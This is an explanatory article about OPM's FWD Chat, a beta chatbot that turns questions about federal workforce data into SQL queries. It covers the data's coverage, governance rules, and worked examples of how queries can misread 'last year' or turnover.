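# FWD Chat: the US personnel office's AI chatbot for federal workforce data

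## Background: the personnel office and its public workforce data

FWD Chat is a public chatbot that answers plain-English questions about the civilian employees of the United States federal government. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human resources agency, released it on 7 October 2026 as a beta, an unfinished version that makers release to the public to see how people use it and what breaks. According to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026), it runs on a language model from OpenAI. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, and it writes computer code the same way it writes sentences. FWD Chat uses that ability to turn each question into a search of records that OPM already publishes.

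FWD stands for Federal Workforce Data, the OPM website that holds the records the chatbot uses. The chatbot has no access to information missing from those records.

### What OPM does and who uses its data

OPM is roughly the executive branch's central personnel department. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Personnel Management (OPM)* lists its main duties as managing the workforce, running employee benefit programs and vetting job candidates. Agencies keep their own personnel records, and OPM collects data from them in a common format. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Workforce Statistics Sources* (2023), the resulting data collection is widely regarded as the most comprehensive resource on the size and scope of the federal workforce.

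OPM's *Federal Employment Reports* lists the President, Congress, government auditors, the media and universities among the data's users. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk Team Gutted Unit That Tracks Federal Staff Hiring, Firing* (2025), a former OPM official says veterinary schools use the data to judge demand for their graduates and decide how many students to admit, because the federal government is the country's largest employer of vets outside private pet practices. The same article describes a power line from New Mexico wind farms to Arizona that had spent 15 years in planning. Federal officials used the data to find out how many specialists the government already had in the two states and could send to help. The official who coordinated the permits said that without a central source, they would have had to ask each agency in turn.

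### How the records reach OPM

OPM's *Data Sources* describes how agencies submit the records through Enterprise Human Resources Integration (EHRI), the system that collects them. A personnel specialist enters a hiring, promotion or resignation in the agency's own computer system. The agency extracts the data, formats it for EHRI and sends it to OPM within five business days of the end of the reporting period. OPM works with the agency to fix transmission and quality problems, then publishes the data the following month. The March 2026 data came out on 6 May and the September data on 4 November, so the newest figures on the site are usually between five and nine weeks old. When a file is late, OPM publishes without it and adds the missing data in a later release.

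Three EHRI feeds supply the public site. (OPM also collects training records, which it does not publish there.)

| Feed | What it holds | How often OPM collects it | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Every active employee on the last day of the month | Monthly | How many IT specialists work in the government? |
| Dynamics | Personnel actions, such as hirings, departures, promotions and awards | Every two weeks | How many federal employees retired? |
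| Payroll | Pay, and the hours employees report, including leave and telework | Every two weeks | How has the use of administrative leave changed? |

Status is a count of people at one moment, and Dynamics is a log of events. The events that matter most for the size of the workforce are accessions and separations. An accession is a person's entry into federal civilian employment as a new hire, transfer or rehire. A separation is a departure for any reason, including retirement, resignation, termination and death. Because accessions include transfers and rehires, they outnumber the people who are new to government. OPM measures the change in the size of the workforce as accessions minus separations. Its *Workforce Changes* gives that difference as -258,108 for the period from 20 January 2025, when President Trump took office, to September 2026.

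Many of the published figures cover federal fiscal years, which run from 1 October to 30 September and are named after the year in which they end. If someone asks in October 2026 how many people the government hired "last year", they could mean fiscal year 2026 or calendar year 2025, which overlap only from October to December 2025.

The Status feed also counts as "active" everyone still on an agency's books, whether or not they are working. The Partnership for Public Service noted in *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE* that the March 2025 files still counted almost all staff of the US Agency for International Development, whom the administration had put on leave and planned to remove. The Deferred Resignation Program had the same effect on a larger scale. Participants agreed to leave by 30 September 2025 (or by the end of December, if they could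 retire) and went on paid leave until then. OPM counts 141,084 people who took the offer, so head counts from mid-2025 overstate how many people were working.

OPM checks the data agencies send, but its checks don't catch wrong values that fall within the valid range. *About our Data (EHRI-SDM)*, an older OPM guide to the system, gives the example of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, which has grades from 1 to 15. A check will catch a grade of 16, but not a grade of 11 recorded for someone who is really at grade 12. The guide also warns that some entries become outdated: a person's education level may date from the day of appointment and omit a later degree.

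### One row per person

The files that OPM offers for download contain record-level data, with one row for each employee or personnel action and no names. Each monthly employment file has over 2 million rows, too many for Excel, according to OPM's *Data Downloads*. The *OPM Federal Workforce Data Portal*, an unofficial guide to the files, lists 31 columns in each, including agency, occupation and age bracket. That is under a third of what OPM holds, since EHRI collects more than 100 items on each employee, according to the Congressional Research Service. OPM also blanks out some fields in sensitive records.

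A table of rows and columns is what Structured Query Language, or SQL, was made for. SQL is the standard language for asking a database for rows, counts and averages. A simplified request for the average federal salary in Ohio might read:

```
SELECT AVG(salary) FROM employment WHERE state = 'Ohio'
```

The database selects the rows of the employment table with Ohio in the state column and averages their salaries. The answer is exact for the data but may not be what the questioner had in mind. In OPM's older guide, nearly all the pay fields are annual rates, which leave out overtime and show a half-time employee at the full-time rate. If "salary" still has that meaning, the query returns the average rate of pay for federal workers in Ohio, not what they actually earn.

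### Who is in the data and who is not

OPM defines federal employees as civilians working for the US government in any department or agency, which excludes military personnel. The definition also excludes contractors, because they work for private firms, even when they do similar work in a federal office.

EHRI does not reach all the civilians either. It covers about 96 percent of those in the executive branch outside the Postal Service, according to OPM. The exclusions that OPM lists fall into a few groups:

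- The Postal Service and the commission that regulates it.
- The main intelligence bodies: the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.
- The White House Office, the Vice President's office, the staff of both official residences and the President's Intelligence Advisory Board.
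- The Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power company) and the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, though the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is formally part of the Federal Reserve, is in.
- Certain kinds of staff: the State Department's Foreign Service, temporary census workers, the Public Health Service's uniformed corps, foreign nationals working overseas, and "non-appropriated fund" employees, whose wages come from sales and fees and not from money that Congress votes, as in shops on military bases.

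The data include almost nothing on Congress and the courts. The older OPM pages list only a few small bodies from those branches, such as the Government Printing Office and the US Tax Court.

OPM's data leaves out about as many people who work for the federal government as it includes, even before counting contractors. In September 2022 OPM counted 2,180,296 people. Budget figures for the same year, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces, put the Postal Service at about 667,000 and the uniformed military at about 1.43 million, and OPM's count includes neither. The comparison is approximate because OPM counts people and the budget office counts full-time equivalents (hours worked divided by 2,080, a standard working year), so ten half-time clerks are ten employees in OPM's data but five in the budget figures.

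Coverage has also changed over time, which affects comparisons across many years. The data stopped including the Foreign Service in March 2006, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation did not report its hirings and departures until fiscal year 2007.

### FedScope and its decline

OPM first put this data online in the fall of 2000, on a site called FedScope. The site offered ready-made datasets, which OPM called "cubes", on employment, accessions, separations, trends and diversity. Users could break them down by agency, occupation, location and other categories. OPM published employment figures four times a year.

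In *Saying goodbye is such sweet sorrow, but alas we must move FWD*, OPM's director, Scott Kupor (2026), described the site's data as months out of date and the system as "just too hard to be used effectively". Kupor was promoting the replacement at the time, but outside users had similar complaints, and some gaps in the public data were long-standing. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that OPM make EHRI's payroll data more widely available, for instance through FedScope. GAO lists the recommendation as "Open – Partially Addressed".

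The data problems worsened in early 2025, when nearly all of the half-dozen analysts and statisticians who compiled the data were laid off or took incentives to resign, three staff members told Bloomberg Government that April. The March 2025 files were the first significant update in months. The Partnership for Public Service objected that OPM had moved firings for discipline or performance into a category called "other separations", together with deaths, just as the administration was using such firings to remove recent hires. When OPM announced an overhaul of FedScope in July 2025, it blamed the Biden administration for the late data. That is at best a partial explanation, given the loss of data staff that spring. FedScoop also reports that OPM began trying to make its data easier to use before Trump returned to office.

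### The FWD site

The new site opened to the public on 7 January 2026, and OPM scheduled FedScope's closure for 28 January. Journalists, researchers and federal managers who used FedScope had advised on the redesign, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

Updates became monthly, and the downloadable files went back to fiscal year 2005. OPM added charts on subjects FedScope had not covered, including telework, administrative leave, retirement eligibility, performance ratings and federal job advertisements. Hours of telework and remote work fell by 75.2 percent between January and October 2025, according to the new data, after Trump ordered most employees back to the office. OPM also removed some data, including race and gender, citing presidential directives.

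Under FedScope, OPM never corrected a quarterly file after releasing it. On the FWD site, OPM reissues corrected files under new version numbers, and by November 2026 the June accessions file was on its fourth version. This improves accuracy, but the same question can get a different answer a month later. OPM's *Release Notes* (2026) therefore advise users to note the version date when they cite a figure.

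On 1 July 2026 OPM added an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another without a person clicking through web pages. It requires no account or password. According to OPM's *API Access*, a researcher's program sends a request to a fixed web address and gets back a list of the available files for employment, accessions or separations. The program then requests each file it needs by year, month and version. OPM's example fetches every September employment file from 2020 onward in about two dozen lines of code.

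People who work with government data mostly liked the new site. The Data Foundation (2026), a Washington non-profit that campaigns for open data, called the modernization "long overdue" and praised the site's timeliness and analysis tools. Its statement came out the day after the launch, too early to judge whether OPM would keep to a monthly schedule. OPM has largely kept to it since, though some files from the Department of War (the name OPM's data now uses for the Department of Defense) have been incomplete.

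The work of outside users shows most clearly what the monthly files make possible. In *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, the data scientist Abigail Haddad (2026) compared January to August 2026 with the same months of 2015 to 2024. Across the government, people were leaving at about the usual rate, and hiring was about a quarter below normal. Hiring had fallen much further in some jobs. The government had hired one food inspector, compared with nearly 300 in a typical year, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had hired six disability claims examiners, when it would normally hire about 1,000.

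Haddad goes through each month's files with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant from Anthropic. This takes some skill with data and code. People without that skill could use the site's ready-made charts or Table Builder, a tool for putting together tables by hand, but they had to know which dataset and filters they needed to answer their question.

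## The release of FWD Chat in October 2026

OPM put FWD Chat online on 7 October 2026, in version 1.16.0 of the FWD site. According to OPM's notes, the same release added the workforce data for August and a redesigned homepage that leads visitors to the chatbot, Table Builder and the data downloads. A second release that day, 1.16.1, fixed minor problems with how FWD Chat displayed on phones.

### What the chatbot offers

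Users type questions about federal employment, hiring, departures or workforce trends. The page also has sample questions. FedScoop mentions three: how many federal employees the government hired last year, what the average salary is by state, and which types of separation are most common. Each matches one of the three record-level datasets that OPM publishes, with hires in the accessions files, salaries in the employment files and departures in the separations files.

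A successful answer comes with a written description, suggested follow-up questions and a downloadable CSV file, a plain-text table that Excel and most other data programs can open. A short table is much more convenient than a full monthly employment file for someone who only wants the average salary in each state.

Users can also open a result in Table Builder and edit it by hand. For example, someone who has a table of average salaries by state can limit it to nurses there, instead of rewording the question in a way the chatbot might misunderstand.

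A panel labeled "How was this generated?" shows the dataset, measure, filters and time period used for each answer. For the sample question about hiring, users can check the panel to see whether the answer covers the last fiscal year or the last calendar year. A separate explanation, "How FWD Chat works", describes how the tool interprets questions and how users can verify the answers.

### Starr's account of the project

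Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, announced the tool on LinkedIn. "It's a beta," Starr wrote. "Use it, try to break it, and hit the feedback button." Starr told FedScoop by email that the project had taken about three months. That puts its start around early July, when OPM opened its API to the same data.

FWD Chat uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to translate questions into SQL, but Starr said most of the refinement before release concerned how the chatbot words its answers. The written description that accompanies each answer "took trial and error to get right". OPM wanted the chatbot to be conversational but keep to the data, without commentary or policy recommendations. That concern was understandable in 2026, because people who ask how many employees the government fired often also want to know whether the firings were justified, and a chatbot designed to be helpful might offer an opinion.

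Starr planned to collect feedback for a month and use it in the next releases. OPM was paying special attention to error messages and to questions that people expected the tool to answer but that it couldn't. Starr said OPM learns what to improve next from the unanswered questions.

This is a sensible way to find missing features but a much worse way to find wrong answers. OPM can see when FWD Chat fails to answer, but if the chatbot gives a plausible number for a slightly different question, OPM learns of the mistake only if someone notices and reports it. The people most likely to notice already know the data well and have the least need for the chatbot.

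The release fits Starr's general approach to government technology. In an August 2026 interview with MeriTalk, Starr said that federal employees have strong incentives to avoid being linked to a failed project, so leaving a broken process alone can feel safer than trying to fix it. Starr wanted government to get better at "embracing measured risk", and OPM had written a statement of where it was willing to experiment. A week after FWD Chat came out, Heckman (2026), in *OPM revamps online pay tables, spearheads AI adoption across federal workforce*, reported that OPM had also refreshed its online pay tables. Starr described the refresh as part of a plan to "make every part of the federal experience tech-first".

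### Changes since the launch

Starr told FedScoop that OPM updates the tool twice a month. OPM's notes for the whole FWD site list releases at roughly that rate before the launch, with two in July, one in August and two in September. The next release they list after 7 October is version 1.17.0, four weeks later on 4 November.

Version 1.17.0 added the September workforce data, except for some Department of War records, and made many changes to personnel codes. Its release notes list no change to FWD Chat, though one may be covered by the line about minor bugs and design issues that has appeared in almost every set of notes since June. As of 23 November, OPM had listed no newer version. In mid-November, the FWD site's menu still labeled the chatbot a "New Feature".

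OPM may still have been working on the chatbot. The November release came out just before the month of feedback ended, so the first real improvements were more likely to arrive in a later version. OPM may also adjust the chatbot without recording the changes in the release notes, which would make the notes consistent with Starr's statement about two updates a month.

Unrecorded changes would be a nuisance for anyone who cites FWD Chat's answers. Corrected data files have version numbers, but the release notes list none for the chatbot. If the same question gets a different answer in December, the cause could be new data, a changed chatbot or a different interpretation of the question. A careful user would save the exported table, the details from the "How was this generated?" panel and the date.

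### Early reception

Few people outside OPM have commented publicly on FWD Chat. The main reactions come from three specialists, all in the same FedScoop article.

Gabe Menchaca, who worked on workforce policy in the Biden White House and is now a senior policy analyst at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, called the chatbot "a great step forward for usability". He also praised OPM's efforts over the past three to four years to make its data easier to use, which would give the Biden administration some of the credit.

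Abigail Haddad, the data scientist who used OPM's monthly files to track the fall in hiring, took part in user testing before the release. She said OPM had made improvements since then: "I tried one of the same queries again and it did better." Her comparison is the closest thing to a before-and-after test in the public reaction, and she knows the files well enough to recognize a bad answer. But it covers only one query, and FedScoop does not report what the query was or what went wrong the first time. Language models can answer the same question differently on different days, so a single better answer is weak evidence of a lasting fix.

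Bernhard Kluger, an OPM official during the Obama administration, was more critical and pointed to a question FWD Chat could not answer. But Kluger too appreciated the agency's openness with data.

All three have professional experience with federal workforce policy or data. A chatbot that takes plain-English questions should most help people without that background, such as a local reporter or a student who doesn't know the term "accession". How well it works for them is still mostly unknown.

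### OPM's own use of AI

OPM's staff had been using OpenAI's products for about a year when FWD Chat came out. Government Executive's *OPM adds OpenAI to its employees' computers* reports that the agency gave employees ChatGPT in September 2025, in addition to Microsoft's Copilot, which they already had. Kupor, OPM's director, said "We're barely doing anything" when asked at the time for a favorite example of AI at the agency.

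At the time, Kupor suggested using AI to sort the tens of thousands of public comments that a proposed regulation can attract, help employees understand their health insurance options, or handle questions to call centers. *AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Ashmore, 2025), which set out the agency's formal plans that same month, included chatbots that would answer staff questions about policy. Neither Kupor's suggestions nor the strategy's examples included a chatbot for the public to query workforce data. The idea may well have come later, which would be consistent with a three-month project in the summer of 2026.

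Starr said at a conference that more than 70 percent of OPM's personnel were actively using at least one large language model by September 2026. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that they could choose among ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude. Some had used AI to build internal dashboards and to rewrite the customer management system at the agency's retirement call centers.

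More employees used OPM's AI tools than were enthusiastic about them. In a June survey, the tools got a net promoter score of 17.9 on a scale from -100 to 100. The score is the percentage of people who would strongly recommend a product minus the percentage who are unlikely to. The director's own office scored 95.7 and the human capital office 64.1, so some other offices must have scored below 17.9. Employees told OPM that lack of time was the biggest barrier to using AI more, according to MeriTalk. The agency has responded by placing engineers in its retirement, finance and legal teams to help staff rethink how they work.

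The price of these tools changed just before FWD Chat's release. OPM got ChatGPT in 2025 through a government-wide deal that charged each agency $1 for a year. On 10 September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced a 27-month replacement starting on 1 October. GSA (2026) describes a 50 percent discount on usage, measured in tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), and no minimum spending. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) adds that the company will waive its usual license fee of $15 per user per month.

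Usage-based pricing matters more for a public chatbot than for a fixed number of staff accounts, because each question adds to the bill and the agency cannot control how many people ask. It is unclear whether OPM pays for FWD Chat through this agreement. Starr named the model in answers to FedScoop, but the article does not identify the contract or state the cost.

### Whether OPM lists FWD Chat in its AI inventory

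Federal agencies must follow AI rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and carry out policy. The main document is memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025. The memorandum, a 2022 law and an earlier executive order together require most agencies to publish an inventory each year of their "use cases", the specific purposes for which they use AI.

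A public beta belongs in such an inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to include pilots and systems still in development, and to err on the side of inclusion when unsure. Agencies may report together some common uses of off-the-shelf products, such as searching for agency information. But OPM built FWD Chat as its own tool, so it would probably need a separate entry.

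FWD Chat might not be in OPM's AI inventory yet because of when the inventory was due. Agencies had to send their 2025 inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026, months before work on FWD Chat seems to have begun. OMB encourages agencies to update the public lists between these annual deadlines but does not generally require it. OPM provides its inventory through its *Artificial Intelligence Policy* page. There is no clear public confirmation that OPM has added FWD Chat.

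OPM's internal AI inventory should already include FWD Chat. Under Ashmore's strategy, a project enters the inventory when it reaches the pilot phase, and OPM flags any AI system it finds running without an entry.

A public entry would be useful because OMB's form requires information that was not in the launch announcement. Agencies must describe any data they used to train the model or evaluate its performance, say whether the use involves personal information they maintain, and link to the source code if it is open. An entry for FWD Chat could show whether OPM tested it on questions with known answers.

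### Whether FWD Chat counts as high-impact

M-25-21 reserves its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), an August memo to agencies, breaks the definition into two conditions, both of which a use must meet to be high-impact. The AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision must have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, such as a person's civil rights, access to employment, or health and safety.

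M-25-21 also presumes that some uses are high-impact unless an agency documents why they are not. These include decisions about the hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal of federal employees. FWD Chat covers several of the same subjects, but it reports figures on past events and does not decide who is hired or dismissed.

Kupor's memo does not mention FWD Chat, but it does discuss a similar use of AI, the analysis of completed hiring actions. OPM considers such analysis generally not high-impact, as long as no individual employment decision depends on the output. By that reasoning, FWD Chat is almost certainly not high-impact either. OPM's AI Governance Board, which the director chairs, makes the formal decision, and OPM does not appear to have published one for the chatbot.

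M-25-21 does not require agencies to follow its minimum risk practices for AI outside the high-impact category. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) gives testing before deployment, an impact assessment and monitoring for harm as examples of these practices. If FWD Chat is not high-impact, OPM can decide under the memorandum whether to measure how often the chatbot answers correctly.

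OPM's written rules are stricter. Ashmore (2025), in *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, says that AI systems need a security assessment and formal authorization before deployment. The plan also calls for an impact assessment, an initial privacy check and a "model card", a short document that typically describes a model's purpose and limitations. If OPM followed the plan, these documents exist for FWD Chat, and OPM could easily tell users about the chatbot's known weaknesses by publishing the model card.

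Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, criticized how agencies apply the "principal basis" test, telling FedScoop that a tool "can have a really significant impact on an outcome" without an agency treating it as high-impact. The complaint was about AI that summarizes and assesses job applicants, which affects individuals much more directly than a statistics chatbot does. It could still become relevant to FWD Chat if officials start to rely on the tool. In his memo, Kupor tells agencies to look at what justifies a decision in practice. If a manager chose which employees to dismiss mainly on the basis of FWD Chat's figures, that use could be high-impact even though answering the public's questions is not.

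## How a plain-English question becomes a database query

FWD Chat sends the user's question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which writes an SQL query. The query runs on OPM's workforce data, and the result appears with a written description. The database counts reliably, and most of the mistakes that matter happen earlier, when the model turns the user's words into a query.

### What OPM has disclosed

OPM has described these steps only in outline. Starr told FedScoop that the chatbot draws only on the EHRI datasets. The API, the downloads and Table Builder use the same data, so anyone who runs the chatbot's query on the same version of the downloaded files should get the same number.

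The name GPT-5.6 covers three models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduces Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper model for everyday work and Luna as a fast model at the lowest price. The general release came on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), about when OPM began work on the chatbot. Starr did not say which model OPM chose. The choice probably involves a trade-off, because a cheaper model lowers the cost of each public question but may handle awkwardly worded ones less well.

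Starr's answers and OPM's release notes also leave out most of the engineering, including what instructions the model receives, whether any software checks a query before it runs, and what happens when a query fails. They don't explain whether GPT-5.6 writes the description that accompanies each answer or OPM's software fills in a template. Starr said the wording took trial and error, which suggests but doesn't confirm that a model writes it.

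### What text-to-SQL systems usually do

Researchers call this task text-to-SQL. Their published systems give a good idea of what the missing steps might be, though OPM may use all, some or none of them.

In the standard set-up that *ErrorLLM* (2026) describes, the model receives instructions, the user's question and the database's schema, which describes its tables and columns. Without the schema, the model would have to guess column names, and might write `salary` for the pay column, which is named `annualized_adjusted_basic_pay` in OPM's files. OPM already has suitable text to supply, because it publishes a data dictionary that defines every field in its three record-level datasets. The model doesn't need any employee records to write the query.

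A company database can have thousands of columns, so some systems pick out the relevant ones before the model writes a query, though this step can discard a column the query needs. The evidence that it helps is mixed. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) tested several ways of narrowing the schema and found that none significantly improved accuracy. Selecting columns by matching words lowered the score of one model, Llama-3.3-70B, by 4.24 percentage points. FWD Chat probably doesn't need this step, because OPM's three datasets have only 31 to 33 columns each, and a full description of them would fit easily into every request.

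Some systems write more than one query. *AutoLink* (2025) has the model draft five, repairs their syntax, runs them and groups the ones that return the same result. It then chooses a query from the largest group, and if groups tie, the model compares the candidates in pairs. Voting is good at removing random errors but does much less to correct a misunderstanding that all the drafts share. If the model interprets "last year" as the last fiscal year in all five, the vote will keep that interpretation even if the user meant something else.

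Another common step is to retry after an error. When the database cannot run a query, it returns a message such as "no such column". The system passes this message back to the model and requests a corrected query. *LitE-SQL* (2025) tested this on BIRD, a standard set of test questions about databases, and found that the first retry brought the largest gain. References to columns that don't exist were the most common error at first and became much rarer after correction.

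A retry only helps when the database rejects the query, though. If the model picks a column that exists but is wrong for the question, the query runs without an error and returns a number.

### Why a computed number differs from a recalled one

A language model can also answer a question about the federal workforce without querying a database. It then produces the text that its training makes most likely. Any figure it gives might come from an old news article, combine several sources or be made up, and the user can't trace it to a record.

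A query avoids this because the database does the counting. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, and OPM published the August workforce data on 7 October, so the model cannot have learned the August head count during training. A correct figure for August has to come from the data. Running the same query on the same version of the files also gives the same count every time, even if the model words its description differently.

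What remains is the risk that the query answers a slightly different question. OPM's data offers several ways for this to happen:

- **Counting the same people repeatedly.** The employment data is a monthly snapshot, so someone who works for the government all year appears in it twelve times. A query that counts every row for a year would return about 25 million employees, when the real figure is a little over 2 million.
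- **Mishandling hidden values.** The pay column contains the word "REDACTED" in sensitive records, according to the *OPM Federal Workforce Data Portal*. An average should skip those records. If a query converts the word to zero, the average comes out too low.
- **Filtering at the wrong level.** OPM's *Getting Started* explains that the data has departments, agencies and subagencies, and that the Department of the Army is an agency within the Department of War. A search for a *department* called Army would find no employees.
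- **Describing the result wrongly.** The query may count all accessions while the sentence above the table calls them "new employees".

Most people would notice 25 million federal employees. An average salary that is 2 percent too low looks just like a correct one.

### A worked example: hiring "last year"

One of FWD Chat's sample questions is how many federal employees were hired last year. The query should use the accessions file, but the model also has to choose which twelve months "last year" covers and whether to count transfers between agencies as hires.

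The two relevant columns in the unofficial *Portal* guide are `personnel_action_effective_date_yyyymm`, the month the action took effect, and `accession_category`, the type of entry. The guide warns that it may contain errors, but OPM's *(Preliminary) April 2024-March 2025 Accessions Dataset* describes both columns under older, shorter names.

The query below is an illustration, not output from FWD Chat. It counts hires in fiscal year 2026 and leaves out transfers:

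```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM accessions
WHERE personnel_action_effective_date_yyyymm
      BETWEEN 202510 AND 202609
  AND accession_category <> 'Transfer in'
```

The first line counts rows, and the second names the table. The condition after `WHERE` keeps only actions that took effect from October 2025 (written 202510) through September 2026. The last line excludes transfers, since `<>` means "is not equal to".

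The next table is also an illustration, with eight invented records and simplified category names. The two columns on the right show the year each record belongs to.

| Record | `personnel_action_effective_date_yyyymm` | `accession_category` | Calendar year | Fiscal year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202411 | Competitive service | 2024 | 2025 |
| 2 | 202502 | Competitive service | 2025 | 2025 |
| 3 | 202503 | Transfer in | 2025 | 2025 |
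| 4 | 202506 | Excepted service | 2025 | 2025 |
| 5 | 202511 | Competitive service | 2025 | 2026 |
| 6 | 202512 | Transfer in | 2025 | 2026 |
| 7 | 202603 | Transfer in | 2026 | 2026 |
| 8 | 202609 | Excepted service | 2026 | 2026 |

(Competitive service jobs follow the ordinary civil service hiring rules, and excepted service jobs are exempt from them.)

The query keeps records 5 to 8, drops the two transfers and returns 2. Someone who asked the question in November 2026 could reasonably have wanted any of these answers:

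| Meaning of "last year" | All accessions | Without transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | 5 | 3 |
| Fiscal year 2026, the last to end | 4 | 2 |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 4 | 3 |

Fiscal year 2025 is on the list because it was the last fiscal year with complete data when FWD Chat came out on 7 October 2026. Fiscal year 2026 had just ended, but the newest data was for August, so a count for that year would have left out September's hiring. In the toy table, the query would have returned 1 on launch day and 2 after OPM added the September data on 4 November.

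In the real data, the choice between fiscal and calendar year affects more than a few records. President Trump ordered a hiring freeze on 20 January 2025. Fiscal year 2025 includes more than three and a half months of hiring from before the freeze, compared with less than three weeks in calendar year 2025. A reporter who wanted to show how the freeze affected hiring could get quite different results depending on which year the query used, though both would be correct.

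The date column also needs care. *Federal workforce flow*, an independent set of charts based on OPM's data, assigns each action to the month it took effect, not the month OPM processed it, and notes that actions filed late can appear in a later monthly release. A query for September hires should therefore filter on the effective date, but the September count may keep rising after it is first published.

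A query that leaves out transfers still counts some people who are not new to government. On OPM's old FedScope site, an employee who moved between agencies counted as a new hire if the move started from an excepted service job or crossed from one type of service to another. OPM's *FedScope Accessions Cube* warns that its count of transfers in is therefore usually lower than its count of transfers out. If the FWD site kept this rule, even the stricter query counts some people who worked for the government the week before. It also counts rehired former employees. The *Portal* guide gives the average length of service in the accessions files as 7.22 years, so many of these people had earlier federal service, though some of it may have been military.

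OPM's *Workforce Changes* page describes accessions as "new hires to government", but its list of definitions also counts transfers and rehires as accessions. If FWD Chat reported all accessions as new hires, it would be following the wording on the *Workforce Changes* page.

Users can avoid most of the trouble by specifying details such as the dates and whether to count transfers, as in "How many people joined the federal government from October 2025 through September 2026, not counting transfers between agencies?" The model then has much less to fill in. It also helps to know roughly how large the answer should be. The FedScope file for fiscal years 2015 to 2019 has 1,278,187 accessions, or about 256,000 a year, including transfers. An answer of 2 million would suggest that the query had counted employees instead of hires.

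### A turnover rate from two questions

A turnover rate shows what share of an organization's staff left during a period. The usual formula is:

turnover rate = separations ÷ average number of employees × 100

OPM keeps separations in one table and head counts in another. Starr told FedScoop that FWD Chat cannot yet combine data from different tables, though OPM would like to add this. For now, it can't answer many ordinary questions. Turnover requires separations and head counts, the net change in an agency's size requires accessions and separations, and the share of nurses hired in the past year requires accessions and head counts.

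OPM has not explained the limit, but it is easy to make mistakes when combining these tables. The records have no names, so a query cannot match a departure to the same person's earlier employment record. It can only match on shared columns such as the agency. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employee records and 1,200 separation records. A query that joins the two tables directly by agency pairs every employee record with every separation record, producing 12 million rows. The correct method is to count the records in each table first and combine only the totals. *Agency Separations Analysis* (Haddad, 2025), a draft study of turnover at federal agencies, uses this method to calculate separate totals for each agency and fiscal year.

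A user of FWD Chat can do the same by hand. Take an invented agency that shrank in fiscal year 2025:

1. Ask how many people left the agency from October 2024 through September 2025. The answer is 2,400.
2. Ask how many employees the agency had at the end of September 2024 and at the end of September 2025. The answers are 10,000 and 8,000, which average 9,000.
3. Divide 2,400 by 9,000 and multiply by 100. The turnover rate is 26.7 percent.

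Haddad uses a simpler version that divides by the head count at the start of the year, which would give 24 percent here. The two methods give nearly the same result for an agency whose size hardly changes, but they differ more when many people leave at once, as happened in 2025.

The timing of the departures also matters. The *Portal* guide counts about 125,000 separations across the government in September 2025, compared with about 20,000 in a typical month. Suppose the invented agency followed an extreme version of this pattern, with 10,000 employees at the end of every month through August and 8,000 at the end of September. The average of the thirteen month-end head counts from September 2024 to September 2025 is 9,846, and the turnover rate is 24.4 percent. The two-point average of 9,000 gives the single low month far too much weight. Users can get a better average for 2025 by asking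 FWD Chat for the head count at the end of each month, exporting the table and averaging the counts in a spreadsheet.

Both questions must cover the same people. If the first is about the Department of the Army and the second about the whole Department of War, dividing one answer by the other gives a meaningless rate. The group covered also determines whether transfers count. Someone who moves from the Treasury to the Department of Veterans Affairs should count toward the Treasury's turnover rate but not the government-wide rate.

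Older data gives a rough idea of normal turnover. Haddad's draft lists 1,113,647 separation records for fiscal years 2015 to 2019. Dividing the yearly average by a workforce of about 2.1 million gives annual turnover of about 10.6 percent, including transfers between agencies.

It is unclear how FWD Chat responds to a direct request for a turnover rate. It might decline or return something related, such as the number of separations. If the answer contains a percentage, users should check which dataset it came from. A rate based on the separations table alone cannot be turnover, because that table doesn't count the people who stayed.

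### The "How was this generated?" panel

The two published accounts of the panel differ. OPM's release notes describe it as a place to review the dataset, measure, filters and time period. FedScoop, whose reporter photographed the chatbot on a screen, reported that the panel identifies the exact SQL query. The accounts could both be accurate, since the panel could show a summary and the query together.

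The exact query is more useful than the summary. A summary might list "average salary" as the measure without explaining how redacted records were handled, while the SQL shows the full calculation. Someone who knows SQL can also run the query, with small changes, on the downloaded files and check whether the number matches. A summary should be accurate if OPM's software derives it from the SQL, but if the model writes it separately, it could describe the query the model was supposed to write rather than the one that ran. OPM has not said publicly which method it uses.

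Readers who know no SQL can still check a good deal, because each item in OPM's list corresponds to a part of the query:

| Item in the panel | Part of the SQL | What to check for the hiring question |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The name after `FROM` | Is it accessions, and not employment? |
| Measure | The words after `SELECT` | Is it a count of records, and not an average? |
| Filters | The conditions after `WHERE` | Does it leave out transfers? Is it limited to one agency? |
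| Time period | The dates among those conditions | Does it start in January or October, and does it end where the data ends? |

In the illustrative query, 202510 and 202609 limit the count to the fiscal year from October 2025 through September 2026. The words in quotation marks are the categories the query includes or excludes.

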